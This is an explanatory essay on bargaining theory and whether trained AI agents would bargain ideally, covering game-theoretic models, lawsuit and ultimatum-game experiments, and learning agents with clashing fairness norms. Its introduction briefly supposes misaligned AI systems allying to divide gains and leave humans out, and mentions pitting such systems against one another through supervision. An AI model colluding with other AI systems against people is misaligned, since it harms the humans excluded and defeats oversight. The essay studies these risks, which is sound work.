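# Whether imperfectly trained AI agents would fall short of ideal rational bargainers

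## What an ideal bargainer is and why bargaining can fail

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide) that covers parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different ones. Economists developed it to study trade and wage talks, and political scientists later used it to explain wars. More recently, AI safety researchers have applied it to misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. If several such systems with different goals came to share power, they would have to divide what they want or fight over it. Game theory describes how ideal agents would handle the division, but it is unclear whether AI training produces anything close to an ideal bargainer. AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical settings step by step until its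 outputs score well.

AI systems could harm humans whether they bargain well or badly. Systems that bargain well could agree to divide the gains among themselves and leave humans out, while systems that bargain badly could fight and harm humans in the process. One idea in AI safety is to play misaligned systems off against each other, for instance by having one supervise another, since systems whose goals conflict with humanity's probably also have goals that conflict with each other's. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* predicts that they would cooperate against humans instead (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities or better). *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies such conflicts, treats bargaining failure between powerful AI systems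 as an existential risk in its own right. It draws an analogy with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when two governments came close to starting a nuclear war that both regarded as a catastrophe.

### The bargaining problem

A bargaining problem arises when several agreements would benefit everyone, but the parties disagree about which is best. The disagreement point is what each party gets without an agreement, and the surplus is the total gain from agreeing. The zone of possible agreement contains the deals that every party prefers to its disagreement point; a deal that leaves some party worse off than no deal is individually irrational. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. Costly conflict is inefficient because it is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached.

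An ideal bargainer reasons without error, forms its beliefs correctly from its evidence and maximises its expected utility, which is the average of how much it wants each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. An ideal bargainer can have any goals.

Suppose two sides, A and B, contest 100 units of a resource. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6 and B wins everything otherwise, but each side loses 10 units whatever the outcome. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 units to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units leaves both sides better off than fighting. This range is 20 units wide, which is the total amount a fight would destroy.

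The reasoning comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The paper shows that if p is A's chance of victory and c(A) and c(B) are the two sides' costs of fighting, both sides prefer a settlement to war when A's share is between p − c(A) and p + c(B). Such settlements always exist if there is one true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the parties can divide the prize finely enough.

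That leaves open which deal in the zone the parties should pick. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the classic answer for two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully aware of each other's preferences. Nash set each side's utility at zero for no cooperation and required a reasonable outcome to meet certain conditions. No other available deal may be better for both, parties in symmetrical positions must gain equally, and removing deals the parties would not have chosen anyway must not change their choice. Choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two gains is the only rule that meets these conditions whatever units are used for each side's utility. In the 100-unit contest, (x − 50)(70 − x) is largest when A's share x is 60, so each side gains 10.

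Nash's own illustration is a barter between Bill and Jack, and it shows that the rule is less obvious than it looks. Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, so that Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, while the product would fall to 56. A bargainer who wanted the largest total would therefore press for a different deal from one who followed Nash, and neither would have miscalculated. (Adding the gains does assume that one unit means the same to Bill as to Jack, which Nash did not.)

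Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model adds the haggling that Nash left out. Two fully informed bargainers take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the prize by a factor δ, which is less than 1. The proposer needs to give the other side only as much as it could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later. If the proposer keeps a share x, then 1 − x = δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the proposer keeps about 53 percent, and the other side accepts at once because it would gain nothing by waiting. Impatience thus produces immediate agreement, but only in a fairly simple setting. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* adds a game between offers, in which the players' actions affect what each earns during the dispute. If the players are patient enough, long delays become possible even when both are fully informed and rational.

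### Why ideal bargainers can still fail

If a zone of possible agreement almost always exists, it is puzzling that rational parties ever fight. Fearon attributes such fights mainly to private information and the inability to make credible commitments.

Private information means facts about a party's strength, costs or wishes that the other side does not know. Suppose A cannot tell whether a fight would cost B 10 units or 30. B will let A have up to 70 units if the cost is 10, and up to 90 if it is 30. A can safely demand 70, or demand 90 and risk a fight, which is worth only 50 to A. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's cost is 30, demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 units on average, which is more than the safe 70. A therefore does better to demand 90, even though it estimates a 40 percent chance that doing so will lead to a fight.

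B cannot solve this by announcing how much a war would harm it, because it would claim little harm whether or not that was true. Fearon's historical example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's Secretary of State had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A signal is convincing if a bluffer would lose too much by sending it. Mobilising troops is such a signal, and it creates a real danger of war.

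*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that some loss from private information is unavoidable when one seller and one buyer bargain over an object. Each alone knows what the object is worth to them, and their ranges of possible values overlap. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, provided that both take part willingly, neither can gain by lying, and no outsider adds money. The seller is tempted to overstate the object's worth and the buyer to understate it. A procedure that guaranteed these sales would have to reward both for honesty, and the rewards would total more than the gains from trade.

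The loss can be sizeable. When every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely for both parties, the best possible procedure produces a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. A simple game achieves this. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the object at 0.50 does best to ask about 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.70 does best to offer 0.55, so a worthwhile sale fails. About 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail this way, but these are the less valuable ones, so the loss is about 16 percent of the possible gain. Two AI systems that captured 84 percent of the possible gain under those conditions would be bargaining as well as any agents could. The theorem requires values to be spread continuously over their ranges. If each party's value can take only two levels, a fixed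 price sometimes secures every worthwhile trade.

Parties who know everything about each other can still fail to agree if neither can make a credible commitment, meaning a binding promise or threat that the other side has reason to believe. Suppose that attacking first in the 100-unit contest raises a party's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, so it needs at least 65 units to stay at peace. B would win with probability 0.55 if it attacked first, so it needs at least 45. Together they need 110 units, but only 100 are available. Many splits would be better for both than a fight, but with nobody to enforce them, at least one side always has a reason to attack.

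Fearon thought a shift in power over time was the more common case. A declining side may attack a rising rival that has no hostile plans, because the rival cannot commit to holding back once it is stronger. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this point to conflict between AI systems and humans, where the systems' abilities might grow in sudden jumps.

Fearon accepted that bargaining can also fail because the prize can't be divided, but he found this explanation less convincing, since the parties can usually add side payments or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are commitment problems too. For example, a lottery over a holy site won't settle the dispute if the loser can't commit to accepting the result.

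Jesse Clifton and co-authors at the Center on Long-Term Risk built on this work to classify the causes of conflict between AI agents. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* keeps private information and the inability to commit, and adds miscoordination. Fearon assumed that rational parties settle on an efficient outcome when a stable one is available. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises its expected utility given its beliefs, which does not ensure that the agents' plans are compatible. A might bind itself to accept no less than 65 units, expecting B to give way, while B binds itself to accept no less than 40. Either side's terms would have left both better off than fighting, but both decisions may have been optimal given what each agent expected of the other. The danger is greatest when agents rush to commit before their rivals do.

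Clifton argues informally that these causes cover every costly conflict between rational agents except a few implausible cases, such as an agent that refuses to cooperate because it fears that its counterpart punishes cooperators. Terminology varies across the field. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "miscoordination" only for agents that share a goal, and would class the clash between A and B as conflict.

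### Flaws in the agent

A fight between two AI systems therefore doesn't by itself show that either bargained badly, because ideal agents can also fail in the ways described so far. Other failures come from a flaw in the agent, and better reasoning or different training could in principle prevent them.

Fearon made a similar distinction for disagreements about strength. If A puts its chance of victory at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, at least one of them is wrong, and no deal satisfies both at the costs assumed above. Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon attributed such disagreements either to private information or to a flaw in the agents' reasoning called bounded rationality, which is a limited ability to work through a complicated problem.

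This distinction is not always clear. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that agents also need priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. Many priors are reasonable, and in machine learning a network's random starting values might determine which one a system ends up with. Two systems could then interpret the same evidence differently without either having made an identifiable mistake.

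Trained AI systems might fall short of ideal bargainers in four main ways. A stubborn agent holds to a demand even when it has evidence that conceding would serve it better. Agents have clashing ideas of fairness when they insist on different fairness norms, which are rules for choosing among efficient agreements. One might want the largest total benefit, for example, and another the best result for the worse-off party. An agent has wrong beliefs about a rival when it misjudges the rival's strength or intentions in ways its evidence does not justify. The best-known case is mutual optimism, where both sides overestimate their chances in a fight. Learned aggression is a liking for conflict, or for a rival's losses, that an agent picked up in training.

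Training could plausibly produce each of these dispositions. A habit of refusing unfair offers protects an agent from exploitation, so a competitive training environment could favour it, and a system could also copy it from human examples. Hammond and colleagues likewise list competition and human data as sources of undesirable dispositions. Spite could arise if developers keep the agents that score best relative to their opponents, because an agent can then get ahead by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's.

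Clifton groups spite with other conflict-prone preferences, which shrink the range of deals an agent prefers to conflict. Suppose each side in the 100-unit contest counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of half a unit to itself. A then prefers fighting to any share below about 57, and B prefers fighting to any deal that gives A more than about 63, so the zone shrinks by two-thirds. If A cared only about B's losses, no zone would be left. A spiteful agent may reason perfectly, so its aggression is a flaw only in the looser sense that it comes from how the agent was made rather than from the bargaining situation.

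Researchers disagree about how much bargaining failures will matter for advanced systems. Some expect efficient deals because they think agents capable enough to be dangerous could also prove their intentions and bind themselves to agreements. Others, including the Center on Long-Term Risk, expect some failures to persist even among highly capable agents. The Center argues that intelligence does not settle which fairness norm to use, since every norm favours somebody and choosing one is therefore also a bargaining problem. It accepts that many advanced agents might be reasonable enough to argue their way to a shared norm, but worries that training may not select for such agents.

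The disagreement over whether AI agents would fall short of ideal bargainers is sharper for some flaws than for others. An agent that loses out because it is stubborn or holds false beliefs has a motive to correct these flaws, and greater capability should help it do so. But an agent that rejects a deal as unfair, or enjoys its rival's losses, may be getting what it wants and so have no motive to change.

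## Human bargainers in settlement talks and ultimatum games

Human bargaining failures are a first guide to what AI systems might inherit, because language models learn largely from human writing and researchers have studied human bargainers far longer than artificial ones. Laboratory experiments are especially useful because experimenters can remove the rational causes of conflict, such as private information, and see whether people still fail to agree.

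### Settling a lawsuit

In the early 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues began a series of experiments based on a Texas lawsuit. In the case, a motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two students play the plaintiff and the defendant, and both know they have read the same 27 pages of testimony. A judge has also read the file and set an award, which the students learn only at the end. Before they negotiate, each student privately guesses the award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and names a settlement they consider fair.

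*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a negotiation in which the students talk for 30 minutes, divided into six rounds. At the end of each round both sides submit a figure, and if the figures overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If they don't, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and the talks continue. If a pair never settles, each side has paid $25,000 in fees, and the judge's award of $30,560 takes effect. In the cash version, every $10,000 in the case is worth one real dollar.

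The surplus from settling in the first round is therefore $50,000, the total fees the two sides would otherwise pay. Neither side has private information about the case, and the experimenter enforces any settlement, so two of the main rational causes of conflict are largely absent. Miscoordination is still possible because neither student knows how long the other will hold out.

The first experiment, published in 1993, used 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that plaintiffs forecast an award $14,527 higher on average than defendants did. The settlement plaintiffs considered fair was $17,709 higher than the one defendants considered fair, a gap of more than half the actual award. Pairs who were further apart took longer to settle and were more likely to reach an impasse.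 The tendency to read the same facts in one's own favour is called self-serving bias, and it produces mutual optimism when both sides have it.

The correlation alone did not show that the bias caused the impasses, since combative people might both make extreme forecasts and negotiate badly. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) tested this by varying when the students learned their roles. One group learned them before reading the file. The other learned them just before the talks, after reading the file, forecasting the award and judging what was fair. The researchers reasoned that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate afterwards.

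Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that students who learned their roles late settled more often and more quickly. Their forecasts and fairness judgments were also less biased. Autor notes that after controlling for differences in perception, when students learned their roles no longer seems to matter. The bias therefore appears to have caused the extra impasses. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got largely the same results.

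Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then tested a remedy on 98 business students. Half of them had to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. The average gap between forecasts was $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others, and 4 percent of them failed to settle, compared with 35 percent. Average legal fees per pair were $13,500 with the treatment and about $27,300 without it, so the treated pairs lost 27 percent of the surplus and the untreated pairs lost 55 percent. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

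The forecasts alone were usually not far enough apart to rule out a deal at the start. If both parties care only about money and don't mind risk, the zone of possible agreement disappears when the plaintiff's forecast exceeds the defendant's by more than the fees they could still save by settling. Those fees were $50,000 at the start, and the forecasts of the ten pairs that never settled differed by $41,800 on average, which would have left a zone about $8,000 wide. But each failed round used up $10,000 of the possible savings, so one failed round would have closed that zone if the forecasts stayed the same. An average untreated pair would still have had room for a deal after two failed rounds, but not after three. A modest bias can therefore prevent a settlement after a delay, because settling no longer saves the fees already spent.

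Professionals may predict case outcomes better than students in a classroom exercise, but it is not clear that experience corrects excessive optimism. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) found excessive optimism only among people playing roles in which they had extensive experience. Babcock and colleagues suggest that litigants would need to lose many trials before they blamed their own judgment rather than unfair judges. Stark and Milyavsky describe a 2008 study of about 2,000 California civil trials, in which 61 percent of plaintiffs and 24 percent of defendants had turned down an offer better than the result they got in court. Lawyers with more years of practice did no better. These figures cover only cases that had failed to settle, and some of the refusals may have been sensible gambles that lost.

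The pattern extends beyond lawsuits. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, studied a laboratory game in which failure to agree led to a strike that was costly for both sides. They found that larger biases about what was fair strongly predicted longer strikes. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe similar biases among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, but that evidence comes from a survey, and Autor points out that negotiators may have answered it strategically.

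Self-serving bias affects both what people expect and what they think is fair, and attempts to reduce it do not work equally well on both. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which participants imagined that one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work and another had worked ten hours, then said what the second person should earn. The same hourly rate would give $35.71, and equal pay would give $25. Participants who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined someone else in that position said $30.29. Both fairness norms are defensible, but people leaned towards the one that favoured them.

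Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the Texas case to 468 law students, this time as lawyers for one side. Listing weaknesses again reduced the bias in their forecasts of the award, but it did not remove the bias in what they considered fair "irrespective of the judge's award". Two negotiators could therefore agree on what the court will award and still disagree about what each deserves.

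### Refusing free money

The ultimatum game shows how much money people will give up to enforce their view of fairness. Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced it in a 1982 experiment. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, the game ends and both get nothing.

A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, since refusing leaves them with nothing. A proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount possible. In experiments, however, proposers typically offer much more, and many responders refuse small offers. Mistaken forecasts cannot explain a refusal, because the responder knows how much money each choice will bring. A refusal also cannot win better terms later if the players meet only once and anonymously.

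Refusing therefore goes against self-interest, but an ideal bargainer could still refuse, since it can have any goals. Suppose the players divide 100 units, and the responder loses half a unit of utility for every unit the proposer gets beyond the responder's own share. An offer of s is then worth s − 0.5 × (100 − 2s) = 2s − 50 to the responder, who will refuse anything below 25. A proposer who knew this would offer slightly more than 25, and no money would be lost. Such preferences cause a breakdown only if the proposer misjudges the lowest offer the responder will accept.

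Such misjudgments are likely when the two sides have different ideas of what is fair. In *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* (2006), Kohnz combines a dislike of unequal outcomes with self-serving bias to study how bargaining can break down. Kohnz considers parties with different alternatives to a deal, since this difference gives each side a reason to think it deserves more.

Ideas of fairness also differ between societies. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2005 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent of the sum, compared with 42 to 48 percent among Western university students. A 2004 review of many ultimatum experiments found systematic cultural differences in responders' behavior but not in proposers', so the evidence for cultural differences is less consistent for offers than for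 responses.

A proposer from a society where people accept 25 percent could offer that much to a responder who expects at least 40, and both would get nothing, though either might have done well in their own society. Learning agents trained separately could face the same mismatch. But direct evidence from humans is limited. Most studies have found less cooperation and more competition between players from different cultures than between players from the same one. The Center considers this weak evidence for clashing norms, because the players may simply have distrusted strangers.

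### When stubbornness pays

A responder who refuses an offer loses money, but can make more overall by being known to refuse low offers. If proposers know that a responder will turn down anything below 40 units, they do best to offer 40, whereas a responder who accepts anything might get only 1. The proposer in an ultimatum game makes a single offer, so the responder gains this advantage only if the proposer already expects low offers to be refused. In longer negotiations, bargainers can build a reputation as they go.

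*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this process. Two bargainers divide a prize worth 1. Each has a small probability of being a stubborn type, who always demands the same share and never accepts less. Otherwise, the bargainer is rational and can imitate a stubborn type. Neither side can tell whether the other is stubborn or pretending.

If bargainers A and B can make offers in quick succession, the first to show any flexibility effectively loses. Once A reveals that it is flexible while B might still be stubborn, B gains by holding out, so A does best to give in immediately. Bargaining therefore becomes a waiting contest in which each side decides only when to concede.

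Let a1 and a2 be the two demands, which add up to more than 1. If player i concedes, it gets the 1 − aj that player j's demand leaves over. If j concedes first, i gets its own demand instead, which is larger by a1 + a2 − 1. Waiting has a cost, because delay reduces the value of the prize to i at a rate ri, called its discount rate. If j were likely enough to concede soon, i would wait, and if j were unlikely to, i would give in now. In equilibrium (a state where neither side gains by changing its plan alone) the two options are equally good for i, and this requires j to concede at the rate

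ri(1 − aj) / (a1 + a2 − 1).

Suppose both sides demand 0.6 and both have a discount rate of 0.1 per month. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per month. Their combined rate is 0.4, so the first concession comes after two and a half months on average. By then the surplus is worth, on average, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80 percent of its original value, so delay destroys about a fifth of it. Abreu and Gul reach the same figure with a different argument. Each rational player expects no more than the 0.4 it could have had by conceding at the start, so together they get at most 0.8. The exact loss is slightly more than a fifth, because two truly stubborn types never agree.

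If each side has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, about 98 percent of pairs contain no stubborn bargainer. Even these pairs delay, which is rational because each bargainer knows the other might be stubborn. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn, and after about 23 months in this example, only stubborn bargainers would remain.

A bargainer does better when it is more likely than the other side to be stubborn. Suppose A has a 2 percent chance of being stubborn and B has a 1 percent chance, with everything else as before. B now concedes at the start with probability one half. The expected payoff of a rational A rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while that of a rational B stays at 0.4. The rational A gains because B has slightly more reason to fear that A is stubborn. When both sides have a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, a truly stubborn type's payoff is only about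 0.0004 lower than that of a rational imitator, because it rarely meets another stubborn type.

Demanding more, however, weakens a bargainer's position. If both sides have a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, and A demands 0.55 while B demands 0.6, B has about a 40 percent chance of conceding immediately. A's expected payoff is then 0.46, compared with 0.4 if A also demanded 0.6. Rational bargainers therefore have a reason to imitate the more moderate stubborn types. Abreu and Gul prove that when bargainers can imitate a wide enough range of demands, delay disappears as stubborn types become rare. But if 0.6 is the only demand either side can imitate, the loss remains about a fifth no matter how rare stubborn types are.

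Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran laboratory experiments based on the model and introduced stubborn types, bargainers with fixed demands. Participants copied those demands, broadly as the theory predicts.

### Which flaws training might remove

These experiments and models suggest that some flaws only hurt the agent that has them, while other dispositions help against some opponents. An agent that privately overestimates its case, and so rejects a settlement better than anything it could win in court, gains nothing from the error. Training that rewards good outcomes should tend to correct this error, since a system can practice on far more cases than a human litigant can.

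Stubbornness is harder to train away because its benefit depends on the other agents being trained. In a hypothetical population, agents divide 100 units in pairs. Two flexible agents split the units equally, and two stubborn agents get nothing. A flexible agent recognises a stubborn one and yields 60 units to it. If a fraction s of the population is stubborn, a stubborn agent earns 60(1 − s) on average and a flexible one earns 50 − 10s. These are equal when s is one fifth. Below that level stubborn agents do better, so selecting the highest scorers would make them more common. At one fifth, 4 percent of meetings would end with both sides getting nothing, and selection would not tend to reduce this.

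Self-serving bias can help a bargainer as well as hurt one. Landeo describes a 2002 model by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino in which the bias works as a commitment device for the party receiving an offer. A plaintiff who sincerely expects a large award will refuse low offers, so a defendant who knows this has a reason to offer more. The bias also makes impasse more likely. The lawsuit experiments do not settle whether it helps or hurts an individual bargainer, because their clearest measure of its cost, legal fees, is for the pair as a whole. Removing the bias from both sides saved money, but a negotiator who gave it up alone might have gotten a worse deal.

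Clifton notes that a system can also pick up human biases by generalising poorly from data about human preferences. Training that rewards good outcomes tends to reduce errors that lower an agent's score, but rewarding an agent for matching human behaviour closely can preserve errors that benefit nobody. Stubbornness could survive both kinds of training, since people display it and some opponents give way to it.

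## Learning agents trained apart with different ideas of fairness

Two companies might each train an AI system to negotiate for them and deploy it without agreeing on a fairness norm. If the systems learned different norms, both could be willing to cooperate and still fail to reach a deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested this with small learning agents. Researchers studying negotiation between learning agents had generally trained both sides together, and most research on cooperation had used games with a single outcome that everyone would recognise as cooperative.

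### A game with two fair outcomes

The researchers used an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

The largest-total norm picks Bach, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. The norm that favours the worse-off player picks Stravinsky, because that player then gets 2 instead of 1. Nash's rule of maximising the product of the gains ties the two concerts at 4, but ranks both below a coin toss that both players can see. If the coin picks Bach with probability q, the first player gets 2 + 2q on average and the second gets 2 − q. The product of these averages is largest at q = 1/2, where it is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

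Each of these norms is impartial, meaning that its verdict would stay the same if the players swapped places. In a symmetric version of the game, where the payoffs are (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, a fair coin toss gives each player 2.5 on average and is acceptable under every impartial norm. Impartiality also rules out some demands in asymmetric games. If the two concerts had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial norm would favour the second, which has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off player. The hard cases are asymmetric games in which each side can defend its choice with an impartial norm.

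### What happened when the agents met

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms that usually produce cooperation. The first, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), has no explicit fairness norm. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its settings to raise its own reward as if the other agent would stay the same. A LOLA agent also considers how its own change will affect what the other agent learns next. If θ1 and θ2 are the two agents' settings, and V1 and V2 are their expected rewards, LOLA changes θ1 at each step by

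δ∇₁V1 + δη(∇₂V1)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V2.

The first term is the ordinary adjustment, with step size δ. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V2 measures how a change in θ1 would redirect the other agent's learning, and ∇₂V1 measures how much that redirection would help or hurt the first agent. η is the size of the step the first agent expects the other to take.

The second algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), follows a norm that the developer chooses. It trains one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to do as well as possible by that norm, and another to minimise the opponent's reward. The agent follows the first policy until it detects cheating, then switches to the second for a while. Some agents maximised the total reward, while others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality in recent rewards.

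The agents played two bargaining games. One was the concert game above, repeated many times, and the other took place on a grid, where a red agent and a blue agent collect coins. They can pick up some coins only by stepping on them together, and one agent gains more from these shared coins than the other. Each agent can also pick up private coins of its own colour. The agents' combined payoff is largest if they always go for the shared coins, while a norm that penalises inequality lets the agent who gains less take a private coin now and then. For comparison, the researchers also used two games with only one obvious way to cooperate. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

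The researchers scored each pair of agents instead of counting how often they cooperated. Scores ran from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for the best possible result under whichever norm gave the pair the higher score. A pair in which one agent always chose Bach and the other always chose Stravinsky would score 0.

Agents trained separately still usually cooperated in the comparison games. In the bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents shared a norm, and sharply when their norms differed. In the grid game, two amTFT agents that both maximised the total payoff scored 0.82, and two that both penalised inequality scored 0.95. A pair with one agent of each kind scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the agents swapped roles.

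The gap between 0.12 and 0.92 probably comes from the private coins. An inequality-averse agent in the poorer position takes them as compensation, and an agent that maximises the total treats this as cheating. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing opponents who were only following a different impartial norm. In the richer position, an inequality-averse agent has no compensation to claim, so it gives the other agent less to punish. If this explanation is right, clashing norms do the most damage when one norm calls for an action that the other forbids.

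Agents could also clash without having learned any explicit norm. In the repeated concert game, separate LOLA runs settled on different efficient outcomes, so agents from different runs failed to coordinate. On the grid, LOLA mostly produced agents that favoured roughly equal outcomes, and they clashed less. Training can therefore push agents towards the same norm without anyone coordinating it. It can also fail to produce the norm a developer wants. Some amTFT agents trained to maximise the total payoff in the concert game learned to choose Stravinsky instead, and the researchers discarded them.

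### Agents that can switch norms

Two amTFT agents with different norms can mismatch forever in the concert game because each has only one norm to follow, even though neither treats the other's choice as cheating. The researchers therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which can switch between norms. Their version of amTFT has a set of acceptable norms and starts with one of them. If the opponent appears to be following another norm, the agent picks again at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour that another norm would not explain.

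Using adaptive agents helped a great deal. On the grid, replacing the inequality-averse agent in the worst pairing with an adaptive one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. Replacing the other agent instead, or replacing both, raised it to 0.91. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of norms did not overlap.

Flexibility can lower an agent's payoff, however. If the first player in the concert game accepts either norm and the second accepts only Stravinsky, they end up at Stravinsky, and the first player gets 2 instead of 4. The first player was right to give way, since refusing would have left it with nothing. But a developer who expects flexible opponents has a reason to build an agent that accepts only its favourite norm, and two such agents with different favourites get nothing. The stubborn bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model create the same problem,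 except that here each side can also call its demand fair.

A cleverer design can't fully avoid this problem. Suppose the first player follows a strategy built for the Bach norm and the second follows one built for the Stravinsky norm, and each strategy is part of an equilibrium. The first player then cannot average more than 2 per round. Otherwise, it would gain by switching to its Bach strategy when both players were following Stravinsky, and Stravinsky would not be an equilibrium. The same reasoning limits the second player to 1. Together they can save at most 3 units per round, compared with 4 or 5 if they shared a norm.

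Agents are not guaranteed even those 3 units. Stastny and colleagues prove that some strategies that work perfectly among agents with the same norm lead to permanent mutual punishment when norms differ. Their experiments also made bargaining easier than it might be in practice, because the agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers supplied both norms in advance.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

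Eight years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a way to limit the damage in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He suggested that an agent accept an unfair deal only if the other side also ends up with less than it would have gotten from a fair one. The other side then gains nothing from a self-serving idea of fairness, but the two can still get part of the surplus.

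In Yudkowsky's example, two programs play the prisoner's dilemma four times. They get 12 units each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always betray each other. The first program treats 12 each as fair, while the second treats 13 for itself and 11 for its partner as fair. If the first program accepted those terms, it would reward the second for its view of fairness. The first program can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because the second then gets less than the 12 it would have gotten from an equal split.

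To find such a deal, each side can list outcomes that start with its own idea of a fair split and get worse for both sides at every step. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. B's list starts with 50 each, and A's starts with 60 for A and 40 for B. Each step takes 2 units from the list's owner and 1 from the other side. The lists meet at 40 for A and 30 for B. If A's list had started with 70 for A and 30 for B, they would have met at 30 for A and 10 for B, so a greedier idea of fairness would have left A with 10 fewer units.

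The same principle works in an ultimatum game, where the responder can only accept or refuse. By accepting with some probability, the responder can produce an expected outcome between a deal and no deal. Suppose A demands 60 of the 100 units and B thinks each side should get 50. If B accepts with probability p, A expects 60p units, which is less than 50 when p is below five sixths. B should therefore accept slightly less than five times in six. A then expects just under 50 units and B expects about 33. On average this loses about a sixth of the surplus, whereas always refusing would lose all of it. B should refuse larger demands more often, so if A demanded 80, B would accept slightly less than five times in eight.

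This works only if A believes that B will carry out the refusals. When B is due to refuse, it can still get 40 units by accepting, so it has a motive to abandon the rule. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by assuming that the agents know each other's source code. The refusal must also be final. If A could repeat the demand once after a refusal, its chance of success would rise from 5 in 6 to 35 in 36, and the demand would be worth about 58 units on average. A could also get a second chance by taking its demand to another responder. Yudkowsky therefore adds that an agent must consider the other side's alternatives when deciding how often to refuse an unfair deal.

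The rule also doesn't determine what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution to that problem, since there is no standard way to compare one agent's utility with another's. In the example, B's refusals protect the 50 units that B believes it deserves. If A had the better claim, the same refusals would enforce an unfair split.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side the share that the other side considers fair for it. In the ultimatum example, A would get 50 and B would get 40, so only 10 units would be lost. This is better for B than random refusals and no worse for A. In the concert game, Armstrong's rule would give the players 2 and 1, which is the limit that Stastny and colleagues later derived. Yudkowsky's lists come close to the same result if each step lowers the other side's payoff only slightly.

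Another commenter objected that, under Armstrong's rule, A loses nothing by claiming more. A would get 50 units whether it called 60 or 90 its fair share, but B's payoff would fall from 40 to 10. Even a slightly spiteful agent would therefore claim 90. A small penalty for greed removes this incentive, so the best rule depends on how much the parties trust each other's motives.

The discussion also covered populations in which some agents are easier to exploit. If a tenth of responders always accept a demand for 60 units, the others must accept it less than about 81 percent of the time, rather than five times in six (about 83 percent), to keep it from being worthwhile on average. Careful responders must therefore waste more of the surplus, by rejecting more often, to make up for the careless ones.

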